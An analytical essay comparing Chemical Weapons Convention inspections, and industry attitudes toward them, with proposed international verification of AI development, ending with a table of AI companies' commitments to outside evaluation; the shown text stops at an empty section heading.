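# Would AI developers and cloud providers accept international inspection modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention?

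## What chemical-weapons inspection asks of a company, and what an AI version would ask

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It entered into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. The ban affects ordinary industry because many chemicals that can serve as weapons, or as ingredients of weapons, are also used in farming, medicine and manufacturing. To check that nobody is diverting these chemicals, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, sends inspectors to commercial plants that governments have declared. The plants are not under suspicion, and inspectors come from time to time to compare the declaration with the site. "CWC-style inspection" means recurring visits like these, made by an international body under a treaty, to declared commercial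 facilities that have not been accused of wrongdoing.

Several research groups have proposed international checks on artificial intelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a government may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust others to do the same, so an agreement could depend on some way of checking compliance. Private companies own much of what inspectors would want to check. Chemical manufacturers helped write the CWC and supported its ratification. Whether AI developers, cloud providers and chipmakers would do the same depends first on what inspectors would ask of them.

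### A routine inspection, from declaration to report

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, by their usefulness as weapons and the amount of legitimate trade in them. A fourth class covers plants that make other organic chemicals on a large scale, since their equipment could make toxic ones too. Each class has its own notice period and time limit for inspections. The table's figures for Schedule 1 come from the UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for British firms. The rest come from the treaty's Verification Annex, which the OPCW publishes. Singapore Customs' *Notification Period* has the same figures for all four classes.

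| Class of plant | Chemicals | Minimum notice | Maximum length of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Developed or used as weapons, little or no peaceful use | 24 hours before inspectors reach the country | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial use | 48 hours before they reach the site | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Past weapons and their ingredients, now in large-scale industrial use | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours |
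| Other production | Unscheduled organic chemicals | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours |

Britain's only declared Schedule 1 facility belongs to a government defence laboratory at Porton Down, so British companies deal with the other three classes. A company whose plant uses a Schedule 2 chemical reports each year to the UK National Authority, the government office that implements the treaty, which passes the data to the OPCW. The declaration lists the plant's owner, location, main activities and capacity, as well as the quantities of the chemical handled and their purposes. It covers the past year and the company's plans for the next. Makers of Schedule 3 chemicals disclose less, because they report their output only in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

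OPCW staff then choose which sites to visit. For Schedule 2 plants, they weigh the risk each poses and must keep the dates of visits unpredictable. For Schedule 3 and other production sites, they use weighted random selection. No site in these classes receives more than two routine visits a year. Each country also has a yearly limit on visits to its Schedule 3 and other production sites combined, which is the lower of 20 or three plus 5 per cent of the declared sites. A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight visits a year.

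In practice, inspections are infrequent. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records five inspections in Britain in 2025. Three were at industrial sites, all in the "other production" class, in which 66 organisations had filed declarations. The UK National Authority says British Schedule 2 sites are inspected every three to four years on average.

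According to the American Chemical Society's website, the plant is chosen from a confidential long-term schedule. Before departure, the team tests and packs its equipment, studies earlier declarations and inspection reports, and drafts a plan, and the OPCW's Director-General signs the mandate for the visit. As soon as the notice reaches London, an official telephones the company. The team usually consists of two to four full-time OPCW inspectors, each of whom the British government has already accepted. Officials meet them at the airport and check their mandate, passports and equipment. Two civil servants and a technical adviser then normally escort them to the plant.

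At the plant, a manager briefs the inspectors for up to three hours on its history, layout and products. The company provides a lockable room, which the inspectors seal whenever they leave it. The inspectors may tour the site before proposing an inspection plan. They then walk through production areas, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment, and sometimes through disused buildings and first-aid rooms. They don't operate any equipment, and plant staff take any samples they want while they watch. The company may ask for managed access, meaning negotiated limits such as covering unrelated equipment, as long as the inspectors can still do their work.

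The desk work that follows resembles a financial audit. Inspectors go through production logs, invoices, import papers and stock counts, covering three years for Schedule 2, and draw up a mass balance. What the plant bought and made, minus what it used, sold and threw away, should match what is in the store. A gap might mean bad bookkeeping or diversion.

The team writes up its preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing the inspection. The company can point out errors and sensitive business information, and British officials check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are not taking any papers without the company's consent. The final report usually follows within two weeks. Minor discrepancies, such as a wrong address, are common, and the company corrects them in its next declaration. An "uncertainty" is much more serious. Inspectors record one when they cannot reconcile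 the quantities or get into an area they need to see. It signals to every member state that the inspected country may be in breach, and in Britain the company may then face prosecution.

For a plant with tidy records, all this takes a few days of staff time every few years. The burden may be lighter in Britain than average, though. The UK National Authority says its inspections run smoothly largely because of its own experience and the firms' preparation, and a company elsewhere might get less help.

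The treaty also allows a harsher kind of visit, the challenge inspection, which any member state can request if it suspects another of a violation. It can cover any site, declared or not, on 12 hours' notice, and can last 84 hours. But the inspected state can negotiate over the site's boundaries and keep inspectors out for up to 108 hours after they land. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a memo from the American think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, attributes this largely to fears that the accused state would refuse entry and that it would retaliate with demands of its own. The inspections companies have received since 1997 are routine visits, which depend on member states paying their dues. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, November 2026) reported that the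 OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, mainly because of unpaid American contributions.

### The companies that AI inspectors would visit

A chemical company usually has the plant, the materials and the records under one roof. In AI, different firms often hold them.

Companies such as Nvidia design the specialised processors that AI runs on, and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make them. An inspector would be able to learn from these companies' production and sales records how many chips exist and who bought them. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They fill data centers with these chips and either use them or rent them out. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. At both kinds of cloud company, an inspector could count hardware, read power meters and ask for logs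 of how many chips each customer used and when.

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general models. They hold the most sensitive material: training code, data, research plans, safety test results, and the model's weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights has, in effect, copied the model. Open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek in China, publish their weights for anyone to download. An inspector would not need to ask for these weights, but might well want to see the training data, methods and computing logs, which a developer can keep private. Once the weights are public, inspectors who visit the developer cannot find out who is running the model or for what purpose.

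Some firms belong to several of these groups. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and trains frontier models, and OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B. Other labs rent their computing from cloud providers. Inspectors could then see the machines at the data center, but not necessarily what they compute, and would have to visit the lab to see the code. They would need both companies to cooperate, and the cloud provider would risk exposing its customers' secrets as well as its own.

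### From counting chips to sitting in the lab

The least that inspectors could ask of these firms is a count of their AI chips. Data center operators would declare how many they have and where, chipmakers would hand over their sales records, and inspectors would compare the two and visit the sites. This would help to show that nobody is hiding a large data center. It would not show what the declared chips are doing, which is harder to verify. A laboratory can identify a chemical from a sample, but identifying a chip doesn't reveal its use, because the same chip can train a new model or answer a customer's questions with an old one.

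*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes mainly technical solutions. In one of their schemes, operators would install purpose-built verification hardware in their data centers. States would also set up a mutually verified data center, which all parties have examined and trust, to check sensitive material without exposing it. A cloud provider would have to accept devices approved by foreign governments alongside its own chips, and a lab would have to let the shared facility process information about its work. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

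Baker and colleagues set out six layers of checking that states could combine. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips do. Network taps could intercept the data that pass between chips, and sensors could measure things like power use. The other three layers, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. The checks would apply to the use of thousands of chips for several months, so they would not affect most small companies.

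One of the methods Baker and colleagues describe closely resembles the mass balance. Trusted computers would re-run parts of a firm's declared work to check the declaration. They would then add up the computing that all the declared work should have needed and compare the total with an estimate from the power meters. Unexplained computing would be the equivalent of a missing drum of chemicals. A lab would have to keep its code and data so that the work could be re-run, and a data center operator would have to let engineers install the sensors. None of this is ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the chip and device layers until research has advanced a good deal. Whistleblowing and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they lie.

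Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would also have inspectors enforce strict limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards the current course of AI development as a threat to human survival. Under their plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. They cite estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, so a developer could not lawfully repeat either run.

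The plan from Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips there. Even a small neocloud would therefore have inspectors on site more or less permanently, whereas a Schedule 3 chemical plant has them for a day. The plan would also ban labs from some kinds of research and use staff interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Scher and colleagues concede that it would impose costs on industry and might leak sensitive information.

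"Whole-lab inspection", described in AI Frontiers' guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026), would give inspectors the deepest access. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier labs, with read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could question employees and use AI agents to search the company's files for violations. A lab would have to build very little because, according to the commentary, most AI companies already log their experiments and record their employees' screens. But it would lose its secrecy toward a rival power. The commentary argues that states can steal such secrets anyway, through spies, hacking and the constant movement of staff. Much of its case depends on that premise, but it only lists ways in which secrets could leak and does not measure how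 much does.

Harack and colleagues say that states cannot yet verify rules on data center computing, while the AI Frontiers commentary says that human inspectors could do it now. They disagree less about technology than about what a firm must be able to keep secret. Harack and colleagues assume that verification has to protect even very sensitive uses of AI, which requires hardware that does not exist yet. Whole-lab inspection can begin at once because it drops that condition. It also differs greatly from CWC inspection, in which inspectors represent an international body, concentrate on declared plants and leave within days. A company could reasonably accept CWC-style visits and still strongly oppose whole-lab inspection.

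### Degrees of acceptance, and whose inspector

A company might accept inspection by campaigning for a treaty, by not opposing one, or by complying only when the law requires it. It might also resist, for instance by lobbying, going to court or moving its operations abroad. Once a treaty like the CWC is in force, grudging compliance is enough, because the treaty binds the state and national law, such as Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, compels the company to admit inspectors. Active support matters more earlier, while governments are negotiating the treaty and legislatures are deciding whether to ratify it.

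It also matters a great deal who the inspector is. A firm that chooses its own auditor can use the contract to limit the scope and require confidentiality, and can hire someone else next time. The firm's own government can compel access, but domestic courts restrain it, and it normally wants its companies to do well. An international or foreign inspector answers to an organisation or state that the firm cannot dismiss and would struggle to sue, and may come from a competitor's home country.

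When OPCW inspectors visit a British chemical plant, government escorts accompany them. The escorts help the inspectors do their job, but they also make sure the inspection stays within the treaty and help the company protect confidential information. The plant plainly does not trust the international inspectors as fully as it trusts its own government. Governments are wary of international inspectors too. Israel signed the CWC in 1993 but has never ratified it, and FDD lists worry about challenge inspections at sensitive nuclear sites as one of the reasons.

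An AI lab that hires a safety auditor, or lets its own government test its models, has therefore not agreed to admit inspectors from The Hague, let alone from Beijing or Washington. But a cloud provider with customers in many countries might prefer an international team to officials of its home government, if those customers feared that the home government would use its access to spy on them.

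## Why the chemical industry backed inspection while drug makers opposed it for biological weapons

American chemical companies once fought controls on chemical weapons. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), describes how the part of the industry that had made poison gas during the First World War lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 agreement that bans the use of chemical weapons in war. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. But by 1997 the industry's main trade association was urging the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), including its inspections.

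American drug makers supported the CWC too, but they opposed routine inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. The chemical and drug industries have much in common, including valuable trade secrets and long experience with regulators, so their differences may show what makes companies willing to admit inspectors.

### From making weapons to negotiating a ban

*Opting Out of the Iron Triangle* (Nonproliferation Review, 2011), by the political scientist Karen Winzoski, traces how the chemical industry changed its mind. In her account, the industry was still lobbying against the Geneva Protocol in the 1960s. HuffPost UK's *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?*, which summarises her research, describes how the Army Chemical Corps and an industry-funded group pressed for more spending on chemical and biological warfare. The Pentagon's budget for research in this area rose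 from $35 million in 1959 to $158 million in 1964. In 1962 ten manufacturers signed contracts to develop defoliants such as Agent Orange, which American forces sprayed in Vietnam.

These contracts turned out badly for the companies. The process that made one ingredient of Agent Orange also produced a highly toxic dioxin, which veterans blamed for their illnesses and for birth defects in their children. The Pentagon's studies of these claims were inconclusive. In 1984 seven companies agreed to pay the veterans and their survivors $180 million, then sued the federal government for a share of the cost and lost. Dow's recruiters had already become unwelcome on university campuses because the company made napalm. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

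By then, large companies were turning down weapons work. In 1981 the Army looked for suppliers of ingredients for the nerve agents sarin and VX, and every large company it contacted refused. The Pentagon got money to build its own plant in Arkansas, but it still needed thionyl chloride, a chemical used to make sarin. Its stocks ran out in January 1990. It asked two manufacturers for 160,000 pounds, and both refused. Five weeks later the George H. W. Bush administration offered to stop making the weapons, and in June 1990 it reached a chemical disarmament agreement with the Soviet Union.

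Winzoski concludes that the refusal left Bush no other option. That probably goes too far, since the Pentagon could have tried to compel the companies under the Defense Production Act. By her own account, the Pentagon chose not to because it expected the industry to use the court case to blame the Army for chemical weapons. Refusing also cost the companies little. The government's most recent offer for the weapons project was $124.5 million, about 0.04 per cent of the industry's $295 billion of business in 1989, and much of the money offered would have gone to state-run plants.

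Admitting inspectors was a bigger step for chemical companies than giving up a small customer. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90 per cent of American chemical capacity, began supporting talks on a global ban in 1978. In 1987 its board formally committed the association to work for the treaty, and executives from ten large companies began to meet government officials regularly. In September 1989 diplomats met representatives of about 95 per cent of the world's chemical capacity in Canberra, Australia. Trade associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia pledged to help achieve a ban, then set up a forum that met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators on how chemical plants work.

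The companies also ran trial inspections and tested the reporting forms, so they had some idea of what a visit would involve before the treaty obliged them to accept one.

In June 1991 the Chemical Manufacturers Association and its foreign counterparts asked for more inspection than the draft treaty required. The draft concentrated on plants that handled listed chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The associations proposed random inspections of every plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients, provided that the procedures protected business secrets. The negotiators accepted much of this, which is why the CWC covers "other production" plants. They did not go as far as the industry wanted, partly because the American government worried about inspectors at sensitive military sites that used the same chemicals.

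The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), the industry's world body, has since described the offer in grander terms. In its *Industry enhances cooperation with OPCW* (2017), Rene Van Sloten, an executive at the European trade association Cefic, says that ICCA's willingness to open plants "anytime anywhere" led to a breakthrough in the negotiations. OTA, writing much closer to the events, described a more conditional bargain, in which more plants would be covered but inspectors would be unlikely to visit any one of them.

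### What the companies feared and what they wanted in return

Companies mainly feared losing trade secrets. Inspection teams would include people from economic rivals and political adversaries of the United States, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) thought some might be tempted to collect more information than they needed. How much a company lost would depend on how often inspectors came, what they already knew, and whether anyone would pay well for the information. But companies already faced many other kinds of industrial espionage, and OTA judged that inspections might add only slightly to the threat. Companies also suspected that compliance would cost more than officials assumed, and OTA expected the costs to be harder on small firms.

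In return, the industry wanted protection both in the treaty and in American law. The treaty provided notice periods, time limits and managed access. The industry also wanted Congress to bar officials from disclosing information a company had marked confidential, and to ensure that competitors could not obtain it through freedom of information requests. It also wanted a simple way to claim compensation, and perhaps for the government to pay for damage caused by dishonest inspectors.

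OTA warned that industry support might turn into a political backlash if the rules were too burdensome, and that companies might go to court to keep foreign inspectors out. It expected companies to fight over the details rather than openly oppose ratification, because the public strongly favoured a ban. The industry's support in 1993 was therefore conditional, although the CMA later told the Senate that its support was unconditional.

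### A damaged image and a voluntary alternative

Winzoski attributes the change to the industry's desire to repair its image. She draws on research into American regulation suggesting that companies will back costly rules if these restore public trust and protect long-term profits. OTA also listed public relations among the reasons the CMA supported a ban from 1978 onward.

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and the share with an unfavourable view rose from 40 to 58 per cent, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one company from another. A careful company's reputation could therefore suffer because of the Bhopal disaster, and the company could do little about it alone.

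The CMA responded with Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme it launched in October 1989, a month after the Canberra conference. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes covering matters such as pollution, plant safety, transport and relations with neighbours. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much a company must cut its pollution. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress once a year. No outsider checked the grades, and by the time King and Lenox wrote, the CMA had never expelled a member for falling short.

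King and Lenox tested whether members cut their toxic emissions faster than other companies. They used the federal government's register of toxic emissions for data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. For each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would emit, then scored each plant by its actual emissions minus that estimate. They combined the scores of each firm's plants and tracked how the combined score changed from year to year.

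Members were larger, better known and dirtier for their size and line of business than non-members. They also improved more slowly relative to their sectors. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, membership was still associated with slower improvement, but the result was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left during the period, which left little data for this stricter test. Members might also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start. The safest reading is that membership brought no visible improvement in pollution, during years when the industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half.

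Later work found worse results for pollution and better results for safety. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and, after adjusting for the kinds of firm that chose to join, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found that members had fewer accidents. Its main estimate was a reduction of 69 per cent, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, although a different statistical method gave a reduction of less than one. The public can see an accident more easily than a slow decline in emissions, which may explain why companies tried harder to prevent accidents.

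When chemical companies with a bad public image wrote their own rules, under Responsible Care, they chose a scheme with no outside inspectors and hardly any penalties. This was partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish one another. But the CMA could have hired outside auditors, and the programme did not require independent certification until 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The industry's damaged reputation therefore better explains why it wanted to be seen supporting a ban on chemical weapons than why it accepted foreign inspectors to enforce one.

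### Exports and the 1997 Senate fight

The CWC restricts its members' trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay out. American companies would have faced those restrictions if the Senate had rejected the treaty, and the CMA made this central to its campaign. *Business backs the CWC*, published by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, quotes a letter to the Senate from CMA president Fred Webber. He wrote that chemicals were the country's largest export industry, with $60 billion in foreign sales, and warned that staying out could mean losing hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and thousands of jobs.

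The working group's other fact sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts, estimated that $600 million a year in sales was at risk, about 1 per cent of the industry's exports. That was enough to justify a lobbying campaign, especially for companies that sold the affected chemicals, but losing those sales would not have threatened the industry's survival.

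Opponents argued that the treaty would burden thousands of businesses and fail to catch cheats. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made that case in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Unverifiable, Unenforceable, and a Burden to Business*. It also linked the CMA's support to the prospect of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. The CMA replied that American export controls would stay in force.

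Critics said the treaty would burden 8,000 companies. The White House put the figure at 2,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists fact sheet, and said 1,800 of those would only have to tick a box showing roughly how much they produced. About 140 companies were likely to receive routine inspections or file detailed reports, and many of them belonged to the Chemical Manufacturers Association. The administration was trying to win a vote when it gave these figures, but they show that the companies with the most to lose from inspection were among those asking for it.

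The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it entered into force. Amy Smithson, an arms control specialist, thought approval should have been much easier, and titled her chapter on the fight "Bungling a No-Brainer" (in a Stimson Center volume by Krepon, Smithson and Parachini).

The threat to exports helps explain how hard the CMA lobbied in 1997, but not why it first represented the industry at the Geneva talks. It had supported a ban since 1978, before negotiators had agreed any trade penalties. A letter to senators is also weak evidence of motive, because lobbyists choose arguments that will persuade their audience, and senators care about jobs. In 1993 OTA had identified another incentive tied to foreign markets. If the United States brought its export controls into line with the treaty, American companies might eventually find it easier to sell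 to member countries that faced strict controls.

### A hand in writing the rules

The CMA also thought it would do better to help shape the treaty than to have a bad one imposed on it. OTA gave this as another reason for the CMA's 1978 decision, and it best explains what the industry did. Industry experts helped write the procedures for visiting commercial plants, and negotiators added provisions that limited how much inspectors could see. This work contributed a good deal to managed access.

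It would also explain why companies proposed more inspection in 1991 rather than just trying to avoid it. Western companies were going to be inspected anyway, and random visits to all capable plants would spread the burden to competitors in other countries. In the 2017 ICCA interview, Van Sloten still praised the treaty for ensuring a level playing field.

It is less clear whether the rules were "coming anyway". The talks had begun in the early 1970s and moved very slowly for two decades. In 1978 nobody could have known that they would succeed. Success became much more likely once the Cold War was ending and Iraq had used chemical weapons on a large scale against Iran, and the industry did most of its work in these later years. The CMA seems to have taken part early because this required little effort, then committed more deeply as a treaty came closer.

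Companies can all want to shape the rules and still want different rules. Drug makers also saw that an inspection agreement was being developed, and they used their influence to keep routine visits out of it.

### The drug industry and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol, or additional agreement, to create one. Under the draft's three main provisions, countries would declare facilities that could make either weapons or peaceful products, an international body could investigate suspected violations, and inspectors could visit declared facilities even without an accusation.

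The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main American drug industry association, accepted the declarations and the investigations but opposed the visits. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, August 2000), written jointly by members of PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists, sets out PhRMA's position. The federation thought the visits were essential, while PhRMA thought they were not worth the risk to confidential information and the sites' reputations.

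PhRMA therefore rejected the part of the protocol that resembled CWC inspection. It could accept investigations more easily because they would be rare, like the CWC's challenge inspections. Each would need evidence of a violation and a vote by the protocol's executive council.

PhRMA also wanted strict terms for any inspectors. Klotz and colleagues proposed that site managers, not government officials, should decide what inspectors could see. The government would need a company's approval for its declaration about the company's facilities, and companies could comment on candidates for the inspectorate. Unlike chemical companies, which had asked for protection against inspectors, drug companies also wanted protection from their own government's decisions.

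Drug makers were already wary of inspection because of a visit to a Pfizer plant in Indiana. Russian officials went there in February 1994 under an agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States to look into one another's biological programmes. The State Department handled the visit badly, and other companies heard about it.

According to VERTIC, a London group that studies treaty verification, American trial inspections in 1995 and 1996 concluded that the loss of information was a problem, while British trials concluded that managed access could deal with it. Its account appears in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011), an online debate run by a network of campaign groups against biological weapons. A 1999 American law called for a fuller assessment of on-site inspections, but five years later the government had not carried it out.

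Some people in the industry thought PhRMA was wrong. *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, contains a plan by 14 specialists, most of whom had worked for drug and biotechnology companies. They proposed trial inspections lasting five days, longer than a CWC inspection of a Schedule 2 plant. Inspectors would tour the site, examine its collection of microbes, take a sample of the finished product, read records and interview staff. Companies could black out confidential details unrelated to the treaty.

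Smithson, who wrote up the plan, recalled in the BWPP debate that an industry group had given the protocol's inspection rules a "D" because they allowed too few inspectors and too short a tour. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already enter an American drug plant without notice, look anywhere and stay as long as it likes. The specialists showed that people who knew the plants well could design an inspection they considered both safe and useful. But CSIS had chosen them, and they did not speak for their companies, which would have borne the losses if the specialists were wrong.

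In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the protocol, and the negotiations collapsed. The US ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the draft would endanger national security and confidential business information, and denied that drug industry lobbying had decided the matter.

Winzoski's thesis, *The effects of American scientific communities and industry* (2007), draws on interviews with people involved in both treaties and concludes that the drug industry played only a minor role in the rejection. The Defense Department and the CIA had their own reasons to object, because inspectors might have exposed secret research on defences against biological weapons. But the industry's demands for managed access had helped weaken the draft, which made it easier for officials to say it would not catch violators. NTI's *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience R&D* (2025) reports that the BWC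 still lacks robust ways of assessing compliance, although its members have resumed discussing verification.

### What differed between the two industries

Drug makers supported some arms control. PhRMA's president wrote to the Senate in support of the CWC, and the Biotechnology Industry Organization supported it too. The treaty placed a fairly light burden on drug makers, because much of the inspection fell on the CMA's members. The CMA and PhRMA differed over inspection of their own members' plants, which the CMA backed for chemical weapons and PhRMA opposed for biological weapons.

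Chemical companies and drug makers had different kinds of secrets to protect. A chemical company's advantage often lies in its equipment, operating conditions and catalysts, which it can protect by covering a gauge or keeping a visitor out of a room. In biotechnology, the secret may be a living organism. According to an American bill quoted by Klotz and colleagues, a single strain of bacteria can represent a large part of a company's investment, and losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. Because bacteria multiply, someone who leaves with a tiny sample may be able to grow more. Inspectors looking for biological weapons would want to examine the microbes.

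Drug companies let FDA inspectors see their processes because they trusted the agency to keep secrets and could not sell medicines without its approval. International inspectors posed a greater risk to those secrets, because they might come from countries where competitors wanted the information, and they offered no approval in return.

The two industries also faced different consequences if the United States stayed out. The CWC needed only 65 ratifications, so it could take effect without the United States, and American chemical companies would then have lost sales to foreign rivals because the treaty restricts trade with non-members. Drug makers did not face this risk, because the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol while it was still a draft, and no group of countries went on to adopt it and restrict trade with outsiders.

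Public opinion gave chemical companies a reason to back inspection and drug makers a reason to oppose it. People already associated chemical companies with napalm, Agent Orange and Bhopal. Opposing a ban would have confirmed what many of them believed, while accepting inspection could improve the companies' reputation. Drug makers were known for medicines and thought they could only lose by being inspected, because a visit from weapons inspectors might itself make a plant look suspicious.

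The chemical and drug industries differed less in their role in drafting than it first appears. PhRMA had a committee on the subject, and the managed access rules in the draft protocol were nearly identical to those that chemical companies had helped to write for the CWC. But drug companies lacked confidence that the rules would work. The chemical industry had spent more than a decade in discussion with negotiators and had tested the procedures on real plants. Drug makers had the Pfizer visit and trials with conflicting results to go on, and their government had its own doubts.

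### Conditions for industry support

The industries differed in several ways at once, so we cannot tell from two cases which difference mattered most. The cases do suggest when a company might campaign for an inspection treaty rather than just obey one. It has to believe that inspectors can do their job without seeing what makes its business valuable, and trials at working sites seem to persuade companies better than promises do. It helps if the company would lose sales if its country stayed out of the treaty, which is likely only if enough other countries would join anyway. It also helps if the public already blames the industry for the danger, because inspection could then help clear its name.

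Inspection also needs the backing of the companies' own government, which may resist even when the industry is willing. In both the chemical and biological negotiations, officials worried about exposing military secrets as well as commercial ones. American negotiators narrowed the chemical industry's 1991 proposal for that reason, and similar worries counted against the biological protocol ten years later.

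Whether AI companies accepted inspection would depend largely on what inspectors asked to see. Counting chips in a data center resembles inspecting a chemical plant, where the operator can cover anything irrelevant to the inspection. Model weights are more like a bacterial strain, because anyone who steals a copy has the whole product. If inspectors needed access to the weights, or to the code and research behind them, AI companies would have the same reasons to refuse as the drug makers did.

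## What AI companies have said and signed about outside inspection

Drug makers accepted some forms of inspection and refused others, and AI companies have begun to decide which they will accept. By early December 2026, two leading labs had invited outside researchers in to study how they train and monitor their models, which is much more access than OPCW inspectors get at a chemical plant. Six companies had promised the White House they would hire auditors. But no leading AI company had publicly agreed to admit inspectors from an international body or a rival country.

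The table lists the main statements and agreements. An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside a lab with ongoing access, much like an employee.

| Date | Companies | Who would inspect | What the companies would open | How far it binds them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | An international agency | Projects above a threshold of capability or computing | Proposal only |
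| May 2024 | Sixteen, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | Outside evaluators, home governments, or bodies those governments approve | Models, where appropriate | Voluntary |
| August 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI | US government | Major new models, before and after release | Voluntary agreements |
| December 2025 | Nvidia | Nobody; the chips' operator sees the data | Location and condition of chips | Customers may opt in |
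| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | US government | New models before release | Voluntary agreements |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | Safety practices, models and training | Public promise |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | An auditor each company hires | Safety controls on frontier models | "Morally binding", no legal duty |
| September and November 2026 | Anthropic | Left to governments | Left to governments | Request to governments |
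| November 2026 | OpenAI | Assessors from four organisations | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Signed agreements of limited scope |

### Early proposals for an international agency

OpenAI made its strongest statement about international inspection in May 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most advanced AI projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

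The three founders proposed that an international authority oversee any project above a set level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed a model. The founders suggested that companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of the scheme, and that tracking computing power and energy use would help. Developers below the threshold would need no licence or audit.

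These powers would go well beyond those of OPCW inspectors, who check what a plant has declared but do not decide what it may sell. But OpenAI took on no obligation, because the agency did not exist and governments were not negotiating a treaty to create it. Altman made the comparison again in February 2026, when he told a summit in New Delhi that the world may need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI. He was predicting what governments might want and did not commit OpenAI to anything.

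Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a similar suggestion in early 2025. He wanted an international research centre for advanced AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and a body like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere.

In its main proposal, *Governing AI* (2023), Microsoft called for national governments to license the most capable models and the data centers that run them. As a large cloud provider, Microsoft would have been among the first to need a data center license.

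The commitment with the most signatures dates from an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also agreed to consider outside evaluations where appropriate, including those by their home governments and by other bodies their governments approve. An international inspectorate could be one of those bodies, but a company would only have to consider its findings, not let its inspectors in.

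The American chemical industry also began by supporting inspection in general terms, but it then ran trial inspections and helped write the procedures. None of the AI proposals came with a trial inspection or a draft procedure, so we can learn little from them about the terms the companies would accept.

### Testing by governments before release

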